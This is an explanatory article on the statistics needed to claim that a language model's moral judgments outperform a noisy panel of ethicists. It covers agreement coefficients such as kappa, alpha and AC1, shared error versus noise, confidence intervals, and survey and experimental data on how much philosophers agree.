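# Statistical requirements for claiming that a model's moral judgment beats a noisy expert panel

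## What does it mean for a model to beat an expert panel on moral questions?

Researchers test the moral judgment of AI models by comparing their answers to moral questions with people's answers, preferably those of trained ethicists. Some researchers have concluded from such tests that current language models judge at least as well as trained ethicists. But ethicists disagree with one another, and no set of correct answers is undisputed. Whether a model has beaten them therefore depends on what its answers are compared with and how one interprets the experts' disagreement. The tools for handling both questions come mostly from psychological measurement, data labelling for machine learning, and the mathematical study of juries.

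Suppose that five ethicists and one model read the same 200 cases. Each case is a single moral question, such as whether a nurse may keep quiet about a colleague's dosing mistake that harmed nobody. All six judge every case "permissible" or "impermissible" without seeing the others' answers. The majority verdict is the one given by at least three of the five ethicists. The numbers below are hypothetical.

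| Split among the ethicists | Cases | Model gives the majority verdict | Model gives the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 4–1 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 3–2 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| All cases | 200 | 160 | 40 |

With these splits, two ethicists picked at random agree on 70% of the cases. The model agrees with a randomly picked ethicist on 74%.

### Three claims in one phrase

"The model beats the panel" can mean that the model agrees with the experts more often than a typical expert agrees with the others. Testing this means measuring how often the model agrees with each ethicist, and how often each ethicist agrees with the other four. The model averages 74% and the ethicists 70%, so the model is ahead on this measure. Scoring against the majority verdict instead favors the ethicists, because each ethicist's own vote counts toward the majority. The model then appears to lose,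 matching the majority on 80% of the cases while the average ethicist matches it on 82%.

A stronger claim is that the model does as well as several experts together. Testing it requires two separate groups of ethicists: an evaluation panel, whose verdicts are used for scoring, and a benchmark panel, whose pooled verdict is scored in the same way as the model's. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose this arrangement in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. They define the model's rater equivalence as the size of the smallest benchmark panel that scores as well as the model. In the example, we can compare the majority vote of three ethicists with the verdict of a fourth. Averaged over every way of choosing the four, the majority matches the fourth on 73% of the cases. The model, at 74%, does slightly better than three ethicists, although a lead of one point on 200 cases may well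 be luck.

Neither comparison shows that the model is right about anything. Claiming that it is correct more often than the experts requires comparing both with the correct answer, meaning the verdict that is right whatever the experts say, if there is one. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, call this the oracle label and complain that many benchmarks confuse accuracy against it with agreement with human labels. Nobody observes it in the example. The table is consistent with the majority being right on all 200 cases, in which case the model is right on 80% and the average ethicist on 82%. But it is also consistent with the model being right on all 200, in which case the average ethicist is right on only 74%.

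Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are 90% accurate. A model that agrees with 90% of those labels may be perfect, or it may be right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and makes as many of its own. Estimating the model's accuracy from its agreement with the labels therefore requires an assumption about how its mistakes relate to the experts'. Xu and colleagues assume, among other things, that where the pooled human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. They advise checking such assumptions on a small set of items with known answers, but it is hard to see where that set would come from for contested moral cases.

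### Why experts split

Three of the five ethicists call the nurse's silence impermissible and two call it permissible. The split may be noise, which is variation in verdicts that averaging over raters removes. Noise arises when, for example, a rater loses attention, misreads a sentence or wavers on a close call. The split may also reflect shared error, a mistake that many raters have in common and that averaging does not remove. Or it may be a legitimate difference of view, where ethicists weigh loyalty against candour differently, still do so on reflection, and have made no mistake.

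The verdicts alone do not separate these. Let each ethicist, independently, have a 60% chance of answering "impermissible".

- If silence really is impermissible and the other 40% are slips, the disagreement is noise. A majority of five ethicists is right with a probability of about 68%, and a majority of 101 with a probability of about 98%.
- If silence is really permissible and something about the case misleads most ethicists, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.
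- If there is no fact beyond what ethicists think on reflection, the 60% is itself the answer, and further ethicists only measure it more precisely.

The probability of a 3–2 split, or of any other split, is the same in all three situations.

A model has its best chance of outperforming the people it learned from when their judgments are noisy. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 finding by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg that a statistical model built to imitate experts' predictions predicted better than the experts did. A plausible explanation is that the model reproduced the experts' general policy without their lapses. By the same mechanism, it would also reproduce any errors the experts shared.

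Shared error limits how accurate a panel can be, however large it is. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Secret voting doesn't guarantee independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), because jurors still share evidence, concepts and methods. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how shared evidence makes votes dependent. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors acquit will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. As such a jury grows, its reliability approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Five ethicists who read the same case descriptions are in much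 the same position. If the descriptions, or the arguments every ethicist learned as a student, are misleading in one case out of ten, even a very large panel will be right on only about 90% of cases.

Researchers can measure the effect in forecasting because the correct answers eventually become known. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* uses data on 6,608 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study.

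*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of the questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. Those who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so the association between being on the same team and sharing errors may not be causal. Ethicists who read and answer one another's papers seem more like teammates than like strangers with the same training, but this is only an analogy.

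The best evidence for legitimate disagreement comes from people who label text for machine learning. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement on more than 30% of the items in two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, and plain error, such as carelessness or misread instructions, accounts for fewer than a quarter of those items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. This is weaker evidence, because disagreement caused by a steady 40% error rate would also persist.

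Asking the same people to review labels later gives more information about errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates item difficulty, raters' lasting tendencies, momentary noise, and lasting differences in how raters interpret an item. It uses 500 sentence pairs that four annotators labelled, giving written reasons, and reviewed two months later without knowing whose labels they were judging. When every departure from the consensus counted as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected counted, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The apparent source of the errors therefore depended on what counted as an error, though the study had only four annotators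 and used sentence pairs rather than moral dilemmas.

### Two conceptions of the target

One view is that each case has a correct answer, which experts identify imperfectly. The other is that a model has only the distribution of considered views to match. If 60% of ethicists would, after reflection, condemn the nurse's silence, the model should estimate that percentage correctly.

Philosophers disagree about which conception fits morality. Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to report facts but hold that none of them are true, while non-cognitivists hold that they express attitudes instead of reporting facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), opponents of realism argue that their views best explain the depth of moral disagreement. Realists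 reply that many disputes turn on non-moral facts, such as whether the death penalty deters, and that emotion and self-interest distort judgment. This reply is less convincing for ethicists, who still disagree despite having training, time and each other's arguments. Whether their disagreements would survive ideal conditions is an open empirical question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), and some realists concede that certain cases have no determinate answer. A moral question can also have a correct answer without full-blown realism, if a society has constructed a standard for itself that existed before the panel voted.

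An evaluator doesn't have to settle this debate but does have to choose a target, because the target determines which statistics apply. If correct answers exist, the evaluator measures accuracy, using the panel's majority verdict as a stand-in for the correct answer. Pooling more ethicists improves that stand-in to the extent that its errors come from noise. If the target is the spread of views, pooling discards it. In that case, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores, which they prove gives an unbiased estimate. The raters are then a sample, and the evaluator has to specify the population they represent, such as all academic ethicists or those of one country or school.

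Two models can tie when scored against the majority verdict but differ when scored against single ethicists. Suppose a second model also gives the majority verdict on 160 of the 200 cases, but its 40 departures all fall among the 3–2 splits. Both models score 80% against the majority verdict. Against single ethicists, the second model scores 78% and the original one 74%, because the second model departs from the majority only where two of the five ethicists do too.

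Someone who believes in correct answers may still have reason to average over single raters. A model that permits what every ethicist condemns may do more harm than one that errs on a close call, and Resnick and colleagues treat averaging as a practical way to give clear cases more weight. But they find no theoretically justified way to score against human verdicts when a correct answer exists, nobody can observe it, and every mistake matters equally. In that setting, a panel of three can even rank two models in the wrong order where a single rater would rank them correctly. They consider such settings uncommon, partly because a concept whose truth nobody can observe is usually subjective. A moral realist would reject that reasoning, and the claim that a model is correct more often than ethicists involves just such a setting unless some mistakes matter more than others.

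### Verdicts, reasoning and appeal

A model can agree with the majority verdict on the nurse for a poor reason, or disagree with it and give an excellent argument. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier evaluations for focusing on verdicts and neglecting reasoning. Haas and colleagues similarly distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them for appropriate reasons. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they warn that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

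Scores for reasoning, like scores for verdicts, need a human comparison. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark that grades a model's analysis of a dilemma against a checklist written by philosophers. Strong models satisfied roughly 60 to 75% of the checklist. Zhu and Lazar note that no philosopher's own analysis was graded the same way, so nobody can tell whether 60% is below, at or above the human level. Scores also depended heavily on the checklist's wording. When Zhu and Lazar used AI models to rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

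A model can also be compared with experts by how readers rate their answers. Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, which Zhu and Lazar list among the optimistic results. These ratings measure how convincing readers find an answer. Even if readers preferred the model's explanations to the ethicists' on all 200 cases, its agreement with a randomly picked ethicist would still be 74%.

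## How is agreement between experts measured?

The five ethicists' 70% agreement is pairwise agreement, the share of cases on which two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict. Most other measures of agreement start from this number and try to correct for agreement by luck, which varies with the cases. For example, if two people each call a random 95% of the cases permissible without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5% of them. Artstein and Poesio (2008) discuss an example with these numbers in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* and conclude that raw agreement is not comparable across studies until researchers adjust it for chance.

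Chance-corrected measures make that adjustment. Most have the same form:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. The measures differ in how they define chance.

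### A table worked by hand

Two ethicists judge 200 cases. The numbers are again hypothetical.

| | Second ethicist: permissible | Second ethicist: impermissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist: permissible | 110 | 35 | 145 |
| First ethicist: impermissible | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

They agree on 110 + 30 = 140 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70.

Cohen's kappa, introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, measures agreement between exactly two raters, correcting for the agreement expected if each guessed at their own usual rate. The first ethicist says "permissible" on 0.725 of the cases and the second on 0.675. If they guessed independently at those rates, both would say "permissible" on 0.725 × 0.675 = 0.489 of the cases and "impermissible" on 0.275 × 0.325 = 0.089, so chance agreement is about 0.579. With an observed agreement of 0.70, kappa is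 (0.70 − 0.579) ÷ (1 − 0.579), or about 0.29.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) sets out the steps for calculating alpha. Alpha estimates chance disagreement by drawing pairs of verdicts from a single pool, regardless of who gave them. The pool holds 400 verdicts, 280 "permissible" and 120 "impermissible", so two verdicts drawn from it differ with probability 2 × 280 × 120 ÷ (400 × 399), or 0.421. The ethicists differ on 30% of the cases, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.421, which is also about 0.29.

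Kappa and alpha differ when one rater condemns more often than the other. If the first ethicist permits and the second condemns in all 60 cases where they disagree, alpha stays at 0.29 because the pooled judgments are unchanged. Kappa rises to 0.35 because the two would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a defect, since a systematic difference between raters is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score.

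Artstein and Poesio consider kappa's definition of chance useful for deciding how much to trust a shared verdict. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two like-minded analysts. But to find out whether other raters would reproduce the verdicts, they recommend measures that calculate chance agreement from all raters' pooled verdicts. An evaluator whose panel represents ethicists in general needs to know this, so alpha is the better choice. The difference shrinks as panels grow, and in one of their studies, with 18 raters, the two definitions of chance gave almost identical values.

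### Larger panels, missing verdicts and graded verdicts

Fleiss's kappa covers panels of more than two. For each case, the researcher counts the pairs of raters who agree. If p of m raters say "permissible" and q say "impermissible", agreement on that case is

(p(p − 1) + q(q − 1)) ÷ (m(m − 1))

When five ethicists split 4–1 on a case, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of ethicists agree, so the case scores 0.6. A 3–2 split has 4 agreeing pairs and scores 0.4, and a unanimous case scores 1. The average score over the ethicists' 200 cases is 0.70. To calculate chance agreement, the researcher squares each kind of verdict's share of all the verdicts and adds the squares.

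Fleiss's kappa also depends on which way the majorities went, which the earlier example did not specify. With the same splits, if half of all verdicts are "permissible", chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. If every majority verdict is "permissible", then 82% of all verdicts are, chance agreement is 0.705, and kappa is −0.02.

Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older measure that calculates chance agreement as if both raters used each category at the same rate. Krippendorff's alpha for unordered categories is nearly the same measure with a correction for small samples. In practice, they differ because Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of verdicts on every case, while alpha can be used when experts skip some cases. For alpha, a case with m verdicts contributes all its pairs of verdicts, each weighted by 1 ÷ (m − 1), so that every verdict counts once. Cases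 with only one verdict are excluded. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters sort 12 items into five categories, and alpha can still be calculated, at 0.743, although 7 of the 48 ratings are missing.

Alpha also handles graded verdicts, such as "fine", "questionable", "wrong" and "very wrong", by weighting each disagreement by the squared distance between the two verdicts. On a ranked scale, that distance depends on how many of the panel's verdicts lie between the two ranks. In Krippendorff's example, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.815 if the five categories are treated as ranks. Hayes and Krippendorff describe a much larger increase, for five raters who judged, on a four-step scale, how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances. Treating the steps as ranks instead of unordered categories raised alpha from 0.48 to 0.76, because most disagreements were only one step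 apart.

Because so much depends on the scale, an evaluator should choose it before seeing the data. Moral verdicts don't always have an obvious scale. An evaluator can order "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible", but it is unclear whether "optional" is closer to "obligatory" or to "impermissible".

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sorts agreement measures by the data they suit. For moral verdicts, the main options are these:

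| Measure | Raters | Verdicts | Allows missing verdicts | Definition of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Two at a time | Categories | No | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories | No | Each rater's own rates |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ranks, with weights the researcher picks | No | Each rater's own rates |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more | Categories | No | One shared set of rates |
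| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or numbers | Yes | One shared set of rates |

For two raters and unordered categories, alpha approaches Scott's pi. James describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but the two differ in the example with one-way splits, where kappa is 0.35 and alpha is 0.29.

### The prevalence problem

Each of the three pairs of ethicists below agrees on 140 of 200 cases. The middle row is the table worked above.

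| Both "permissible" | Both "impermissible" | Splits | Cohen's kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 30 and 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 30 | 35 and 25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 140 | 0 | 30 and 30 | −0.18 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Kappa falls down the column because chance agreement becomes more likely as one verdict comes to dominate. A formula in Artstein and Poesio shows that when two raters condemn equally often, kappa is the difference between two shares. The first is the share of acts rater A calls impermissible that rater B also calls impermissible, and the second is the share of acts A calls permissible that B calls impermissible. Kappa is therefore 70% minus 30% for the first pair and, if we ignore the slight unevenness of the splits, 50% minus 21% for the second. For the third pair it is 0% minus 18%, because those two ethicists never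 condemn the same act.

Chance-corrected agreement can be low even when raters seldom differ, which researchers call the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. In *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), three annotators decided whether each of 100 questions from Danish citizenship and residence exams required culture-specific knowledge. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.25 because almost every answer was yes. If one rater gives the same verdict every time and the other disagrees at least once, Cohen's kappa is exactly 0, however often they agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports such zeros from checks on a system that extracts AI harms from social media.

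One remedy is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets chance agreement at the level for raters who use all verdicts equally often. With two possible verdicts, PABAK equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) presents PABAK's dependence on observed agreement alone as an advantage, because prevalence then has no effect on it. That dependence is also the main objection to PABAK, since the adjusted figure is just the raw 70% on another scale.

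Prevalence-adjusted kappa also equals an older measure called S when there are only two possible verdicts. Hayes and Krippendorff object that S rises with the number of available categories, even unused ones. If the ethicists had a third option, "it depends", and neither ever chose it, S would rise from 0.40 to 0.55 even though their verdicts stayed the same.

The other common remedy is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, who blames the paradox on kappa's formula for chance agreement. If a share p of all verdicts is "permissible", chance agreement for AC1 is 2p(1 − p). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this can never exceed 0.5. For Scott's pi and Fleiss's kappa, chance agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so it rises as verdicts become more lopsided, while chance agreement for AC1 falls. For the third pair of ethicists, chance agreement is 0.745 by the usual formula and 0.255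 by Gwet's. AC1 for the Danish questions was 0.88.

One problem with AC1 is that the third pair has the highest value of the three, 0.60, though the two never agreed that an act was impermissible. AC1 values also don't translate into kappa values, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading them on the verbal scale that researchers use for kappa.

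Artstein and Poesio consider the low kappas justified. They take reliability to mean being able to tell categories apart, which requires raters to agree on the rare category when there is one. They grant that most of the verdicts may still be correct, because even careless raters are mostly right on a set where 95% of the answers are the same. Their position seems sounder for moral judgment, because ethicists who permit almost everything will nearly always agree with each other and with any equally lenient model.

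No single number is enough to measure agreement between experts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and alpha for AI models acting as safety judges, because lopsided verdicts are common in safety evaluation. A study of ethicists could report the same measures, along with the underlying counts so that readers can calculate any other coefficient.

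### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often call a kappa of 0.65, for example, "substantial". The label comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Its example uses two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. The published counts give Cohen's kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, respectively.

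To keep their wording consistent, Landis and Koch labelled kappa values below 0 "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They gave no argument for the divisions, which they called "clearly arbitrary" but useful for discussing one specific example. Later accounts have overstated the scale's purpose. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, for example, states that Landis and Koch recommended it as a guideline for practitioners.

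The stricter cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He justified 0.80 by noting that correlations between coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was lower. He allowed tentative conclusions for values between 0.667 and 0.80. Artstein and Poesio note that he proposed the lower boundary very cautiously and that by 2004 he considered even 0.80 a low standard. In 1996 the linguist Jean Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics and applied it to a version of kappa instead of alpha.

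Other authors use different thresholds. A 2002 textbook by Neuendorf found that only values of 0.90 or more would be acceptable to everyone, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls anything above 0.6 generally acceptable.

None of these arguments was about experts on contested questions. Krippendorff wanted to know whether coded data could support further analysis, and his coders followed written instructions, whereas ethicists are asked to use their own judgment. James cites Wong and colleagues, who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks and that researchers should compare a result with a replication of the same task.

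The cut-offs also require more raw agreement than their values suggest. If two ethicists each call 70% of cases permissible, they would have to agree on about 86% of all cases to reach an alpha of 0.667, and on about 92% to reach 0.80.

### Confidence intervals

Researchers sometimes test whether kappa is significantly above zero. Cohen himself called a significant result trivial, since raters are expected to do much better than chance. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of kappa values consistent with the data.

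For large samples, kappa's sampling distribution is approximately normal, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A simple approximation to the standard error is

√(A(1 − A) ÷ N) ÷ (1 − C)

where A is observed agreement, C is chance agreement and N is the number of cases. For the worked table, this is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.421, or 0.077. The interval is therefore 0.29 ± 0.15, from about 0.14 to 0.44. With the same proportions, the margin would be ±0.30 at 50 cases and ±0.07 at 1,000. (The formula treats chance agreement as known. Allowing for error in that too makes the margin slightly smaller here, about ±0.14 at 200 cases.)

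On the Landis and Koch scale, the interval runs from "poor" to "moderate" at 50 cases and from "slight" to "moderate" at 200. At 1,000 cases it fits within a single label, "fair". Lopsided verdicts tend to widen the interval, because higher chance agreement shrinks kappa's denominator.

Published intervals are about as wide. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two people who coded the same 40 newspaper articles reached a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Pooling three such pairs, who coded 120 articles in all, gave a kappa of 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85. For the Danish exam questions, the interval around 0.25 ran from −0.05 to 0.51.

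Krippendorff holds that the distribution of alpha is unknown, so researchers usually simulate it by bootstrapping. They draw a new data set of the same size at random from the observed one, with repeats allowed, compute alpha, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Hayes and Krippendorff did this 10,000 times for the 40 newspaper articles about the political challenger and got an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around the alpha of 0.76. They also estimated the probability that the true alpha is below a required minimum, which is more informative than a verbal label. This probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80.

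An interval of ±0.05 from 40 articles looks too narrow because the procedure draws pairs of verdicts, and pairs on the same article are not independent. Five raters make ten pairs per article, and one confusing article can affect all ten. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) reports much better intervals from a jackknife, which recomputes the coefficient with one unit left out at a time and measures how far the result moves.

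Adding more cases removes only some of the uncertainty about how often experts agree. If two ethicists judge 1,000 cases, we learn quite precisely how often those two agree, but very little about how often another two would.

### Agreement, truth and noise

Artstein and Poesio point out that even an alpha of 0.95 does not rule out shared error. Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of their judgments. Close colleagues may agree because they know what the study is for, and James adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce agreement too. For example, an evaluator could raise alpha by instructing the ethicists to condemn every broken promise.

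A low value is just as ambiguous, because it can reflect random error or a difference in principle. The two ethicists in the worked table split on 60 cases. They may hold the same principles and each make random errors on about 18% of the cases, which would produce roughly that many splits. Or they may make no errors but hold different principles, so that the first permits 35 white lies that the second condemns, and condemns 25 cases of eating meat that the second permits. The counts could be the same under both explanations, and kappa, alpha and AC1 would then be the same too. The explanations differ in which cases the ethicists split on, but the table records only totals.

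Whether experts' disagreements follow a pattern matters for models that learn from their verdicts. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned successfully from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but did badly with highly reproducible labels when the disagreements were patterned. An evaluator can look for a pattern by sorting the disagreements by topic, or by asking the same ethicists to judge the same cases again some weeks later. Random errors would mostly fall on different cases the second time, while a lasting dispute, such as one over white lies, would reappear on the same cases.

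## How much do professional ethicists agree, with one another and with themselves?

The largest source of data on philosophers' moral views is the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online in late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, endorse more than one, or say they were undecided or found the question unclear.

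Two of the questions concern a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the trolley problem, someone can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge will save the five. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.5% of respondents thought one ought to switch the trolley, 12.6% thought one ought not to, and 24.9% gave some other response.

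If we pick two respondents at random, the chance that both say "switch" is 0.625 × 0.625. Adding the same product for the other answers gives the chance that the two agree:

0.625² + 0.126² + 0.249² = 0.391 + 0.016 + 0.062 = 0.47

Even 47% overstates agreement, because it treats all the "other" responses as a single answer. PhilPapers' detailed *Survey Results* for this question show that 7.7% of respondents were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 5.1% found the question too unclear. Most of the remaining "other" responses were alternative or combined views. Counting each kind of response separately lowers agreement to 42%, while leaving them all out raises it to 72%. An evaluator who makes every ethicist choose would probably get a figure in between, such as 62% if those who gave no listed answer split evenly.

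The same calculation for other moral questions gives these figures:

| Question | Most common listed answer | Agreement, counting "other" as one answer | Agreement, leaving "other" out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | Switch (62.5%) | 47% | 72% |
| Footbridge | Don't push (55.8%) | 41% | 60% |
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics (25.0%) | 26% | 34% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible (81.4%) | 68% | 76% |
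| Capital punishment | Impermissible (75.0%) | 60% | 69% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible (64.2%) | 48% | 64% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible (47.1%) | 32% | 40% |

The question about normative theory offered deontology, which centres on duties, consequentialism, which judges acts by outcomes, and virtue ethics, which centres on character. Among respondents who chose exactly one, agreement was 34%, barely above the 33% expected from an even three-way split. Philosophers therefore agree more on many verdicts than on the theories behind them, although the minimum possible agreement is higher for questions with two answers, at 50%.

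Specialists in normative ethics agree with one another slightly more than other philosophers do. Among those who chose a listed answer, 87.8% of the specialists would switch the trolley, compared with 82.1% of the rest. Two randomly chosen specialists would therefore give the same answer about 79% of the time, compared with about 71% for two other philosophers. The corresponding figures for the footbridge case are 63% and 58%.

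The difference may not come from expertise. Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God (78% against 17%), and Bourget and Chalmers point out that people's existing views may influence which specialism they choose. The same could be true in ethics.

Bourget and Chalmers do not report chance-corrected agreement. A single question is not enough to estimate it, because observed and chance agreement are then the same sum of the squared answer shares, and Fleiss's kappa is about 0. The three questions answered "permissible" or "impermissible" allow a rough calculation. Average agreement on them is 70%, and 61% of the pooled verdicts are "permissible", so chance agreement is 52% and kappa is about 0.37.

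That value depends heavily on how the questions are worded. If all three had yes-or-no answers and the one on capital punishment asked whether it is wrong, most answers to each question would be "yes" and kappa would fall to 0.01, even though nobody's views had changed.

### Ethicists who advise hospitals

Clinical ethics consultants advise staff and families about individual patients, so their work is closer to judging cases than a survey of philosophical positions is. There is little evidence on how often they agree. Fox and Stocking (1993) studied what consultants would recommend for patients in a persistent vegetative state, and Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed up with *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*. Asking many consultants about the same condition is a good way to measure agreement, but the literature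 seems to contain no kappa or alpha for consultants to compare with values from other fields.

England's Health Research Authority coordinates 67 research ethics committees, which review studies on human participants, and has several of them review the same project to check their consistency. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, sorted the points in the committees' minutes into themes and calculated the ratio of top themes to all themes. The ratio measures whether committees raise the same issues, not whether they reach the same verdict. Two committees could reject a study for unrelated reasons, or raise the same concerns but disagree about whether they should stop the study. Committees also deliberate, and many of their members are not ethicists, so their consistency is weak evidence of how much individual ethicists agree.

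Consultants' recommendations may not be their own opinions. *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give* describes how a consultant whose view is not widely shared can give that view, the common one, or both. If some panel members report the professional consensus, the panel will agree more often without containing more independent judgment. An evaluator can reduce this problem by telling the experts whether to give their own view or the consensus.

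Professional guidance can also lead consultants to disagree. The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports on a study of the references that clinical ethicists cite. Two of the most frequently cited were statements by professional societies on potentially inappropriate treatment. The statements define such treatment differently, so they can support opposite recommendations about withdrawing life support from the same patient. Consultants who follow different statements may therefore disagree with one another even if each is self-consistent.

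### The same ethicist under different conditions

If an ethicist judges the same case differently depending on its wording or what came before it, at least one of those judgments is hard to defend, whatever one thinks about moral truth. Schwitzgebel and Cushman first tested this in 2012 by giving philosophers and other academics pairs of moral cases in different orders. They found that order influenced the philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's.

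In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two trolley-type cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the usual case of switching tracks. The other involved either pushing a man into the path of a runaway boxcar or dropping him there through a trapdoor.

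Switching got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally bad when switching came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the order at random, so the gap implies that at least about 30% of these specialists would have answered differently on whether the cases were equally bad if they had seen them in the other order. With only 99 specialists, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 18 percentage points either way.

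A second test used a choice between two rescue programmes with the same expected number of survivors. One would save a fixed number of people for certain, and the other was a gamble that would save everyone or nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would "die", and 32% chose it when the description gave the number who would "be saved". At least 47% of them would have chosen differently under the other wording. The effect on non-philosophers was about the same size (83% and 43%).

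Nothing Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried detectably reduced these effects. They told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait before answering, which roughly doubled the time spent on the trolley cases. They also looked separately at philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said their opinions had been stable beforehand. These subgroup comparisons had less statistical power, so a modest benefit of specialised expertise remains possible.

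Tobia et al. (2013) tested philosophers for actor-observer bias, in which people judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else would perform it. Philosophers showed a bias about as large as other people's, but in the opposite direction. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that experts' personality was related to their judgments about free will. That finding is about lasting differences between people, so it is not evidence that any of them contradict themselves.

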